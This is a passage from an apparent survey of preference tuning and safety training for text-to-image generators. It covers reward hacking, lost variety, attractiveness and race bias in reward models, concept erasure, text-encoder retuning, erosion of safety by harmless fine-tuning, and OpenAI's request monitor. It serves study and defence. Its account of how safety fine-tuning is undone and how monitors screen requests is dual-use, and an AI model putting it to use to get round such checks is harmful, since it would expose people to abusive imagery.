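| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

The realism score rose in every case. Where HPS was part of the reward, the aesthetic score fell by 0.07 to 0.09, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. Another model, GPT-4o, gave all these scores, so they are indirect evidence of what people would see.

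The size of the generator also matters. Training on HPS alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's consistency and realism, but it improved the 1-billion-parameter model on all three measures, raising realism by about 0.10. A weak generator may have enough real faults that even a crude reward helps. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) describes a similar contrast in inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2 gives higher scores to pictures with bright light, rich detail and vivid colour. Training on it made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures unnaturally garish, but it suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures are plain. Averaging several reward models gave balanced results on both generators.

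### Penalties, mixed rewards and rewards that keep learning

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, but it can remove most of the improvement in the score. Mao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO. Training on PickScore without a penalty raised that score from 21.70 to 22.82, but human evaluators rated the image quality below the original model's. With a penalty, the score rose only to 21.84, about an eighth of that gain. On a separate task, which was to draw requested words, accuracy reached 0.80 with the penalty and 0.91 without it. In the original Flow-GRPO work, a GenEval run with a penalty trained for longer and reached the same score as a run without one, so the loss depends on the task, the strength of the penalty and the training time. Mao and colleagues found the strength hard to set, because a large coefficient stops the model from learning and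 a small one still allows hacking.

Mixing rewards avoids that setting, but the weights for each reward are just as hard to choose. When Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore and text accuracy together, accuracy reached 0.91 but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the original.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that training with either single or mixed rewards usually aims for the same high score on every prompt, even though the best attainable score differs between prompts. For example, a foggy harbour may never score as highly as a carnival on a reward that favours colour. If training keeps pushing the harbour image towards the carnival's score, the generator can only get closer by adding things that raise the score but don't fit a foggy scene.

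Their method sets a target for each prompt instead. It generates many candidate pictures and keeps each one unless another scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the other pictures' scores towards those of this group. GPT-4o checks for early signs of hacking. When it finds them, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. People preferred the results in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. But only 17.1 per cent of the pictures beat the baseline on all four rewards, 3.4 percentage points more than with the strongest competing method. Average scores can therefore improve on all four rewards while most pictures get worse on at least one.

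Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, keeps updating the reward model during tuning. It compares the generator's pictures with reference pictures and, once the generator's average score exceeds that of the references, retrains the reward model to tell the two sets apart. A trick that has begun to earn high scores then stops working. PickScore reached 22.78, almost the same as with unpenalised Flow-GRPO. Twelve expert evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality in 70.0 per cent of comparisons, although PickScore training still reduced quality somewhat relative to the original model.

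Another version drops the preference model. It judges pictures with DINOv2, a general vision network, plus a small classifier that learns to separate the generator's pictures from reference pictures. Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the resulting pictures to those of the original model's in 72.4 per cent of comparisons, while PickScore rose only to 21.90. The method has to train a second model alongside the generator, and it needs reference pictures, eight per prompt in the main experiments. Those came from Qwen-Image, a newer generator, so training moves the generator toward Qwen-Image's style instead of toward pictures that PickScore scores highly. Mao and colleagues also use this effect to give the generator an anime style, by supplying anime pictures as references.

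Raising a score does not always lead to hacking. Li, Han and colleagues trained ExploreNet only on GenEval2, which checks a picture's content with specific questions. Its HPSv3 score also rose, from 7.69 to 8.80, as did its ImageReward score, from 0.93 to 1.28. Annotators preferred its pictures in 67.2 per cent of comparisons with the original model and Flow-GRPO. In Hong and colleagues' study, however, preference scores fell during training on prompt-matching rewards. The two studies used different generators, rewards and methods, so they do not show which rewards are safe to push.

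### Losing variety

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures lost variety with 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts or photographic tones. The researchers tested the FLUX.1-dev generator before and after Flow-GRPO training on HPSv2.1. The reward rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while their measure of style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.044 and tonal variety fell from 0.408 to 0.168. Prompts describing different people produced nearly identical faces, and prompts for black-and-white or low-key photographs produced the tuned model's usual look. Since the prompts asked for these differences, the tuned model had lost part of its ability to follow instructions. Its GenEval score also dropped, from 0.663 to 0.517.

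Adding CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its prompt brought GenEval back to 0.636, but style coverage recovered only to 0.133. Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the reward. They noticed that a glossy picture got a lower, more sensible score when they added the word "realistic" to the text that the reward model compares with the picture. Their method uses the untuned generator's pictures to learn a numerical adjustment to that text's internal representation, then keeps the adjustment fixed while it tunes the generator. Style coverage rose to 0.253, above the original generator's level, and HPSv2.1 reached 0.343. The reward rose less than with Flow-GRPO, but some of Flow-GRPO's gain came from making pictures glossier.

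Liu, Huang and colleagues instead reward the generator for variety. For each prompt, their program measures how different the pictures look and sorts them into clusters. If there are $N$ pictures for a prompt, each picture in a cluster of $n_k$ earns a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$. If 15 of 16 elephants face the camera and one stands side-on, the factor is 4 for the side-on elephant and about 1.03 for each of the others. In one run, a side view appeared at step 720, and the bonus kept such views from disappearing later in training. A picture can also stand out because it is bad, so the method still depends on the quality score to reject failures.

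Liu, Huang and colleagues also limited the penalty to the first four denoising steps, because early steps affect variety most. When they let pictures share their early steps, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the change in variety. The ordinary KL penalty is weakest in the early steps because it is divided by the noise variance, which is largest at the start, so they removed the division. They left the later steps unpenalised so that training could still improve detail.

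On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the average perceptual difference between pictures was 0.152 with their method and 0.128 with Flow-GRPO, at nearly equal PickScores. Across two generators and two rewards, the improvement ranged from about 14 to 19 per cent. DreamSim, the network used to measure this variety, also formed the clusters during training, so the measurement is not fully independent of the method. Other measures improved too, including the statistical distance from the original model's pictures, which was 43.1 with their method and 56.2 with Flow-GRPO. The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, because the penalty slowed its quality gains too much for a direct comparison.

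The survey by Liu, He and Li covers DisCo, which deals with a narrower case, the same face repeated within one picture. DisCo compares all the faces in the picture and lowers the reward when they look too alike.

### Faces and bodies

A preference for attractive people can enter the data even when raters try to judge technical quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 participants rank sets of four faces. The instructions described the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the photographs removes most differences in technical quality, yet participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. They did so whether asked to judge image quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006), with a stronger effect for the latter.

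The bias could distort leaderboards. When Mannering and colleagues simulated a ranking from these choices, attractive AI faces scored 124 Elo points above less attractive real ones, which means winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. When they paired more attractive real faces with less attractive AI ones, the real faces led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller.

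They then edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as age, hair and face shape, and scored the 16,000 resulting pictures. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. ImageReward's correlation was 0.30 and disappeared when the captions described each face in detail. Its annotators had clearer instructions to judge fidelity, which may explain the difference. Edited faces can contain artefacts, so the team also scored real photographs with HPSv3 and found a correlation of 0.35 in each of two datasets.

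Fine-tuning two generators on preference scores, one on HPSv2.1 and one on PickScore, made the faces they produced more attractive according to a separate classifier, and also younger and more often female. A stronger test used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" with PixArt-α and ReNO, a method that adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a reward. ReNO raised the pictures' HPSv2.1 score from 0.284 to 0.348, and their predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure match to the prompt as well as appeal, but raising it made the faces attractive when the prompt asked for the opposite.

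*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ReNO to study bodies and race. The prompts included ordinary scenes such as a woman holding a mobile phone. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some women wore less clothing than in the starting picture. A prompt filter would miss this because the prompt contains nothing sexual.

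For race, the researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and then optimised that noise to raise each reward score. Of the pictures that first showed people who were not White, 89.2 per cent showed White people after optimisation with HPS, 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent with CLIP. Part of this shift may be the generator returning to its usual output, since the search had found unusual starting points. But the shift differed greatly between rewards, and race changed much less often when the researchers minimised the scores instead, which suggests that the rewards also contributed.

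Direct scoring supports that. On matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or sex, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, score differences between men and women followed US employment statistics. A reward model can therefore score a picture of a typical doctor higher than an equally good picture of a less typical one. The direction of the bias depends on the reward and the prompt. ImageReward turned more than 39 per cent of women into men in the noise experiment, whereas Mannering and colleagues' fine-tuned models produced more women.

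ReNO does not change the generator's weights, so its results show the direction in which a score pushes pictures but not how far a particular tuned model will move. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the same image rewards to tune the weights of a video generator. They found that White people were over-represented in preferred pictures in both HPSv2's dataset and Pick-a-Pic, that the reward models amplified the imbalance, and that tuning passed it on to the videos. Tuning also made a person's apparent sex and ethnicity more stable from frame to frame, which improved video quality but also made the stereotype more consistent.

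Correcting the score is comparatively easy. Mannering and colleagues add a multiple of predicted attractiveness and a constant to each score, choosing both numbers to remove the statistical link between score and attractiveness while changing the scores as little as possible. Calibrated on 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 on 9,000 others. This result covers only the scores, and a generator tuned on the corrected reward could still exploit errors in the attractiveness classifier. Cai and colleagues intervene earlier, training reward models on preference data with a chosen mix of people, and present this as a way to steer the tuned model's output.

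### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

Some users want a blurred, harsh or gloomy picture. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each to request two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They then compared a conventional picture made from the original caption with one that matched the rewritten caption.

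In three examples, HPSv3 scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt and gave the conventional one the higher score each time. The gap was widest for a prompt that asked for poor lighting and missing background detail, where the conventional picture scored 11.56 and the other 0.17. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically score 10 to 15.

Guo and colleagues accept conventional beauty as a default but object when it overrides an explicit request. They do not call this a technical failure, since HPSv3 was built to predict general taste. They trace part of the problem to HPSv3's data. Besides the screening against professional artists described earlier, nearly 89 per cent of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and training used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. Such filtering raises agreement but also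 removes cases in which some people liked the harsher picture, so a reward model trained on the rest has few examples in which that picture is the right answer.

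## Training a generator not to produce harmful images

Preference tuning can reward a harmful picture if it is attractive and matches the prompt, so safety fine-tuning needs its own training signal. Researchers have supplied one by selecting the training images, changing the denoising network, and changing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into the numbers (its embedding) that guide the network.

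Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 and tests it on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Researchers usually check the results with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which flags pictures that look inappropriate for any reason, including violence. Harmful rates depend heavily on the test set-up, so comparisons between papers mean little. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 48.9 per cent for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, while *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.1 per cent for the same model and prompts.

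### Filtering the training data

The most direct approach is to remove harmful images from the training data and train on the rest with the same objective. In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) estimated the effect by comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2.1, which they treat as the same model retrained on safe data. On four sets of unsafe prompts, version 2.1 produced 64 to 78 per cent fewer exposed body parts. They attribute the remaining exposure to the model's ability to combine parts of harmless images into a harmful one. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to filtering.

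Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training. A developer who discovers a new kind of harm after release would have to train the model again, so most research looks for ways to change a finished model.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes a generator's weights so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. In 2023 Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues set the pattern with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). The developer supplies only a phrase, such as "nudity", and no pictures. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c,t)$ be the frozen original's noise prediction for the phrase $c$, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)$ its prediction without any prompt. The difference between them is the effect of the phrase. ESD trains a copy of the network to minimise

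$$\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\Big(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)-\eta\big[\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c,t)-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2$$

The copy learns to ignore the phrase if $\eta=0$, and to move away from what the phrase describes if $\eta$ is positive. For example, if the original predicts 0.5 at one point in the image with the phrase and 0.3 without it, the target is 0.3 for $\eta=0$ and 0.1 for $\eta=1$.

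One version of ESD, ESD-x, adjusts only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt acts, and the other, ESD-u, adjusts the remaining layers. According to Kumar and colleagues, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in pictures the original model made from the I2P prompts, 312 after ESD-x and 121 after ESD-u. UCE, which calculates the change to the cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, left 182. Two later methods removed more than either version of ESD. RECE, which builds on UCE, left 66, and AdvUnlearn, which applies ESD's loss to the text encoder and trains it against adversarial prompts, left 23.

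Removing one harmful concept from a generator may leave others in place. In tests by Poppi and colleagues, an erasure method called SalUn cut the rate of harmful images from 24.1 to 15.0 per cent for sexual prompts, but only from 42.0 to 39.0 per cent for violent prompts. The developer has to name each harm in advance, and many erasure methods need a separate round of training for each one.

### Retuning the text encoder

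Changing the denoising network affects every picture it makes. For SafeText, Hu, Jiang and Gong left that network alone and retrained only the text encoder, using 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where users share them. Writing $\tau$ for the original encoder and $\tau_s$ for the new one, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big\|\tau_s(c)-\tau(c)\big\|+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big|\cos\big(\tau_s(c),\tau(c)\big)\big|$$

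with $\lambda=0.2$. The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were. The second is smallest when the new embedding of an unsafe prompt is at right angles to the old one. Direction matters far more than length here. When the researchers changed embeddings by the same amount in two ways, turning them removed 99.3 per cent of exposed body parts, and lengthening them removed 35.7 per cent.

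On the same four sets of prompts, SafeText removed 98.7 to 99.4 per cent of exposed body parts, compared with 80 to 87 per cent for ESD. The tests covered only sexual content and nudity. The loss does not specify what an unsafe prompt should produce instead, so the picture may have little to do with the request.

ShieldCLIP gives the encoder a destination. Poppi and colleagues took 195,000 ordinary photographs with captions, had a language model rewrite each caption around a harmful concept, and generated a picture from the result. If the trainable text encoder is $\mathcal{T}$ and its frozen original is $\mathcal{T}_0$, the main losses for a safe caption $t$ and its unsafe rewrite $\bar t$ are

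$$-\cos\big(\mathcal{T}(t),\mathcal{T}_0(t)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\cos\big(\mathcal{T}(\bar t),\mathcal{T}_0(t)\big)$$

The first loss preserves the safe caption's embedding, and the second moves the unsafe caption's embedding to the same place. A prompt for a bloodied patient should then produce something like the original scene of a patient. Corresponding losses apply to the image encoder, and additional terms keep text and images consistent with each other.

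An earlier version, Safe-CLIP, treated everything the pipeline generated as unsafe. That is often wrong. For example, a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. In the new dataset, 39 per cent of generated pairs combine a safe caption with an unsafe picture or the reverse, and in another 9 per cent both are safe. ShieldCLIP therefore labels captions and pictures separately and redirects only the unsafe ones. Software assigns the labels, and people agreed with 86 per cent of the text labels and 81 per cent of the image labels.

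With ShieldCLIP, the rate of harmful images on I2P fell from 38.1 to 3.5 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 33.6 to 4.6 per cent for SDXL. NudeNet and Q16 labelled both the training images and the test outputs, so the test somewhat favours ShieldCLIP.

### Training on safe and harmful pairs

DPO needs only pairs of images in which one is better, and "better" can mean safer. For an unsafe prompt, SafetyDPO (2025) uses a harmless image as the winner and a harmful one as the loser. Its data cover more than 30,000 prompts.

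Poppi and colleagues provide the most useful comparison across approaches because they ran SafetyDPO and many other methods on the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures generated from I2P prompts that were harmful. DES, like ShieldCLIP, retrains the text encoder to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts while keeping those of safe prompts in place.

| Method | Part changed | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL |
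|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.1 | 33.6 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 37.0 | 33.4 |
| UCE | Denoising network | 24.3 | 38.8 |
| SafetyDPO | Denoising network | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 21.8 | 8.2 |
| DES | Text encoder | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| ShieldCLIP | Text encoder | 3.5 | 4.6 |

A method that works on one generator may fail on another. UCE increased the number of harmful images SDXL produced. DES did much worse on SDXL than on the older model, partly because the only version of DES released for one of SDXL's two text encoders targeted sexual content.

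SafetyDPO looks far weaker in Kumar and colleagues' nudity test, where they counted 425 exposed body parts, against 646 for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested a version built on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and counted body parts instead of harmful pictures, so this result and the stronger one may both be right.

### Reinforcement learning with a safety direction

SafetyDPO learns from stored pictures, while reinforcement learning uses pictures made by the current generator. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a reward that does not favour explicit pictures when the prompt is explicit. Kumar and colleagues built such a reward from the image and text encoders of HPSv2, the CLIP-based reward model, without training a new reward model. HPSv2's ordinary score is the dot product $z_I\cdot z_T$ of the picture and prompt embeddings, each rescaled to length 1.

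The team first had the text encoder process a set of safe descriptions and a set of unsafe ones, which they call anchors. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction $v$ that points from unsafe to safe. If a prompt's embedding points away from safety ($z_T\cdot v<0$), the program shifts it before scoring the picture:

$$z_T'=\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\|z_T+\alpha v\|},\qquad r=z_I\cdot z_T'$$

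with $\alpha=0.5$. Safe prompts keep their ordinary score.

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, the first measuring safety and the second measuring everything else in the scene. An explicit prompt has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8). An explicit picture that matches it exactly scores 1.00, and a clothed version of the same scene, at (0.1, 0.995), scores 0.74. The shift changes the prompt's embedding to (−0.1, 0.8), which becomes about (−0.12, 0.99) after rescaling. The explicit picture now scores 0.87 and the clothed one 0.97. Pictures of the requested scene still score high, but the clothed version now ranks first. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and much smaller gaps between scores, but GRPO, the group comparison described earlier, uses only the differences among pictures for the same prompt.

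The team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on eight GPUs with a KL penalty. They used more than 1,900 prompts for images containing nudity, written with the chatbot Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. They also trained a version with only unsafe anchors, which penalises harmful pictures without steering the model in a safe direction.

| Version | I2P pictures flagged by Q16 (%) | Exposed body parts on I2P | FID on ordinary captions |
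|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.9 | 646 | 37.35 |
| Safe and unsafe anchors | 18.07 | 31 | 52.28 |
| Unsafe anchors only | 33.43 | 15 | 48.50 |

The paper's abstract quotes 18.07 per cent and 15 detections together, but they belong to different versions. No single model achieved both.

The version with both kinds of anchor improved on harms that its unsafe training prompts did not cover. The share of its pictures that Q16 flagged fell from 46.3 to 17.3 per cent for violent prompts and from 47.9 to 15.9 per cent for self-harm. The share for illegal activity fell less, from 40.0 to 26.0 per cent. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the safety direction generalises, but a general change in the generator's style could also explain it. The reward comes from a preference model that gives higher scores to bright, vivid pictures, and a generator that shifts towards that style will make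 fewer gloomy or disturbing ones regardless of what it has learned about safety.

The quality results are also mixed. The FID (Fréchet inception distance), where lower is better, rose from 37.35 to 52.28, compared with 40.73 for ESD and 37.41 for UCE. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on generated pictures and argue that it reflects a change in distribution more than a loss of quality. The match between prompt and picture hardly changed, and the score on GenEval, which tests object counts, colours and positions, rose from 42.08 to 47.83 per cent. Most of that gain came from adding harmless prompts that resemble GenEval's own, since training on the nudity prompts alone raised the score only to 44.12 per cent.

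The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. Simply penalising pictures for matching the nudity prompts lowered an automatic nudity score from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID in that test worsened from 91 to 167. The steered reward lowered the nudity score to 0.002 with an FID of 99. However, a different set of safety anchors, which ChatGPT wrote to cover a wider range of harms, cut the GenEval score to 10.8. A developer would have to check each new set of anchors before relying on it.

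### Leaving the denoising network frozen

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, also use reinforcement learning, but they train a small separate network and leave the generator's weights unchanged. Every few denoising steps, this network receives summary statistics of the half-finished picture and an estimate of how harmful the result will be. It then chooses a strength $a_t$ between 0 and 1, and the program corrects the noise prediction:

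$$\tilde\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon_t-\kappa\,a_t\,d_t$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the maximum correction. To find $d_t$, the program compares the effect of the user's prompt with the effect of an unsafe phrase at each point in the image. Where the two effects have the same direction, $d_t$ takes the smaller one. Where they have opposite directions, $d_t$ is zero, which protects parts of the scene unrelated to the harm. The reward increases when the estimated harm falls and decreases with the strength of the intervention. At the end, it also includes scores for the finished picture's safety, beauty and match to the prompt.

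On ordinary unsafe prompts, reinforcement learning cut the harmful rate from 41 to 21 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 44 to 23 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model. FID rose from 14.43 to 15.76 on the first model and from 13.97 to 16.31 on the second. SAFREE, which filters the prompt's embedding without training, reached the same harmful rates but produced slightly worse images, with FIDs of 17.12 and 16.99. When reinforcement learning was run without the final quality scores, FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose to 18.43.

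Newer generators often use a language model as their text encoder, so they can be steered with a safety direction taken from another language model. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, calculated this direction in one language model from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They then used harmless text to find the corresponding direction in the encoders of FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, and added it to each prompt's representation during generation. The generator's developer therefore needs no harmful data. Both this steering and Han and Lee's network are additions to the generator, so a downloaded copy is no safer without them.

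### Editing an autoregressive generator's codebook

Autoregressive generators build a picture from a codebook, a list of visual tokens, and have no denoising steps to correct. The model takes each token's embedding as input when it predicts the next token, so changing the codebook changes the rest of the image. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) changes the codebook to remove harmful content, using a unified model that evaluates its own output.

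The model generates pictures from a set of prompts, picks out the harmful ones, and rewrites their prompts with as few changes as possible to make them safe. The program compares the token embeddings for each harmful prompt with those for its safe version and averages the differences over all pairs. Details such as the background should mostly cancel out. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the few main directions $V_k$ in the averaged difference, and the program subtracts them from the codebook $W$:

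$$W_{\text{proj}}=W\big(I-\lambda V_kV_k^{\top}\big)$$

This step alone damages the pictures. On harmless captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 30.48 to 26.11. A second step therefore fine-tunes the codebook on safe pictures but allows only changes at right angles to the harmful directions, so that training should not restore the harmful content. After this step, the score recovered to 30.19.

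On the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, the share of harmful pictures fell from 12 to 4 per cent for sexual prompts, from 39 to 21 per cent for violent ones and from 53 to 32 per cent for shocking ones. FID rose only from 68.83 to 70.66. LlamaGen and four other generators showed similar reductions. Repeating the two steps for three rounds, ending with 300 pairs of prompts, lowered the violent rate for Janus-Pro to 20.5 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent when the program used all 300 at once. More rounds brought almost no further improvement. The method needs no human labels, but it does not account for harm that the model fails to recognise in its own pictures.

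### Damage to harmless pictures

Removing one concept can also damage harmless ones, because the model uses the same weights for many concepts. ESD's loss has no term for prompts other than the phrase to be erased, so it doesn't stop a change aimed at "nudity" from affecting images of swimwear, classical sculpture or a doctor listening to a patient's bare chest.

Erasing a concept can also degrade pictures unrelated to it. Kumar and colleagues found that after RECE removed nudity from a model, the model's accuracy at drawing two requested objects together fell from 39.65 to 27.02 per cent. On ordinary captions, the erasure method EraseDiff raised FID from 37 to 308, which means the pictures had largely stopped resembling photographs. SalUn raised it to 71, and UCE left it almost unchanged.

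Hu, Jiang and Gong generated images from the same safe prompt and starting noise before and after tuning, then compared them using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. ESD averaged about 0.51 and SafeText about 0.21. LPIPS counts any change, including harmless ones, so ESD's images may be different without being worse. FID between the two sets of images was also higher for ESD, at 47 to 56, than for SafeText, at 28 to 32.

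These tests use plainly safe prompts, but damage is most likely for prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Civitai rates how unsafe each prompt is from 0 to 32. Hu, Jiang and Gong took safe prompts from those rated 0 or 1 and unsafe prompts from those rated above 8, then used a classifier to remove doubtful cases. A prompt for a patient without a shirt could easily fall between the two groups. SafeText's training would then neither protect nor target it, and its safe test set from Civitai probably has the same gap.

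The nudity counts give some indirect evidence about related harmless content. Of the 646 body parts that NudeNet found in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, 342 were feet, bellies or armpits, and 304 were breasts, genitals or buttocks. Kumar and colleagues' main version reduced the first group to 27 and the second to 4. The version with only unsafe anchors reduced them to 12 and 3. Its lower total therefore comes almost entirely from showing fewer feet, bellies and armpits, which the benchmark counts as an improvement in safety. Many of those body parts probably belonged to people who were otherwise undressed, but they can also appear in harmless pictures, such as one of a doctor examining a foot. The erasure method MACE was more selective, cutting bellies from 171 to 19 but leaving 39 of the 42 feet.

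### Harmless fine-tuning that undoes safety training

People who download a generator often train it further, to draw their dog or imitate a style of cartoon. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training survives such fine-tuning. The team took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made safer by 11 methods and fine-tuned each one on data with no harmful content. A general dataset contained about 5,000 everyday photographs with captions. Other datasets had captions in Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi, or contained artwork or medical images. The team gave the fine-tuned models harmful prompts and used NudeNet and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, to judge the results.

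The most thorough of the three fine-tuning methods updated all the weights of the denoising network for 10 to 20 passes through the data. The second updated only the cross-attention layers. The lightest ran for one to three passes and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Hobbyists also commonly use LoRA.

The table shows results for seven of the methods. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) is another form of concept erasure. The first column of figures gives the safety score before fine-tuning, which is 100 minus the harmful rate. The other columns give robustness scores from 0 to 1, where higher means that safety held up better.

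| Method | Safety before | All weights, general data | LoRA, general data | All weights, other languages | All weights, art and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 93.8 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 92.6 | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 99.8 | 0.726 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| ESD | 93.6 | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| MACE | 99.6 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
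| AdvUnlearn | 89.4 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| FMN | 88.4 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

These scores work as a ranking but do not show how much the rate of harmful pictures rose. Alam and colleagues define robustness as $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in the harmful rate after fine-tuning. A model whose harmful rate did not change would therefore score 0.5, and SalUn, which started with a harmful rate of 0.2 per cent, could not score above 0.55. Its published score of 1.000 must come from some other calculation. The paper's example pictures show models producing explicit images after harmless fine-tuning, but it does not report the harmful rates needed to judge how often this happens.

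Even as a ranking, the results show that safety before fine-tuning was a poor guide to safety afterwards. MACE and SalUn were much safer than RECE before fine-tuning but less safe after fine-tuning on general data. AdvUnlearn left very little nudity in Kumar and colleagues' count but ranked second to last here. For most methods, captions in other languages reduced safety more than English ones. ESD, for example, scored 0.684 after training on general English data and 0.227 after Arabic. LoRA reduced safety less than full fine-tuning for several methods, and smaller LoRA matrices reduced it less than larger ones, but LoRA did not protect AdvUnlearn or FMN. ESD and UCE kept the same order on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so the problem is not limited to old models.

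Fine-tuning improved FID for every method and improved or preserved the match to the prompt, so someone who checked only image quality would judge it a success. The improvement also suggests why safety erodes. Safety training often makes a model worse at ordinary pictures. Further training on ordinary pictures rewards the model for undoing that change, and nothing in the harmless data rewards it for keeping the harmful concept suppressed.

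The main experiments used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the highest the team compared. Lower rates did less damage, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

A company that hosts its own generator can repeat its safety tests after every update and retrain the model if it fails. In a small trial, repeating the original safety method restored 86 per cent of the earlier safety level for RECE, 81 per cent for ESD and 60 per cent for FMN. With open weights, each person who adapts the model has to do that work, and someone who has trained it to draw a dog has no obvious reason to test it for nudity or violence. The original developer cannot recall the copies. Deliberate attempts to get round safety training also succeed against many of these methods, though success rates vary widely. A developer who releases weights should therefore test them again after typical harmless fine-tuning, including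 in other languages, because a low rate of harmful images at release applies only to the unmodified model.

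## Refusals and filters around the generator, and the harmless requests they block

A company that hosts its own generator can add checks around it and change their rules without retraining the model. Such checks also suit harms that depend on context, such as whether the person pictured is real, because erasing a concept from the model cannot take context into account. But they miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. For example, a filter meant for pornography might block a request for "a doctor listening to a patient's bare chest" from someone preparing a first-aid leaflet.

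### One request through OpenAI's checks

Suppose the leaflet's author uses ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and uploads a photograph of a colleague as the patient. Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policy and refuses it if the two conflict. In the previous version, safety classifiers did this check, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). A classifier sorts text into fixed categories, whereas a language model can in principle take account of the words "for a first-aid leaflet".

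A second model, the monitor, then examines the text and the photograph. OpenAI trained it to reason about the user's intent and the content policies. For edits, the system analyses them together, because each can be harmless alone. For example, a photograph of a clothed colleague and a sentence about a bare chest are each allowed, but a user who submits both is asking for a partly undressed picture of a real person.

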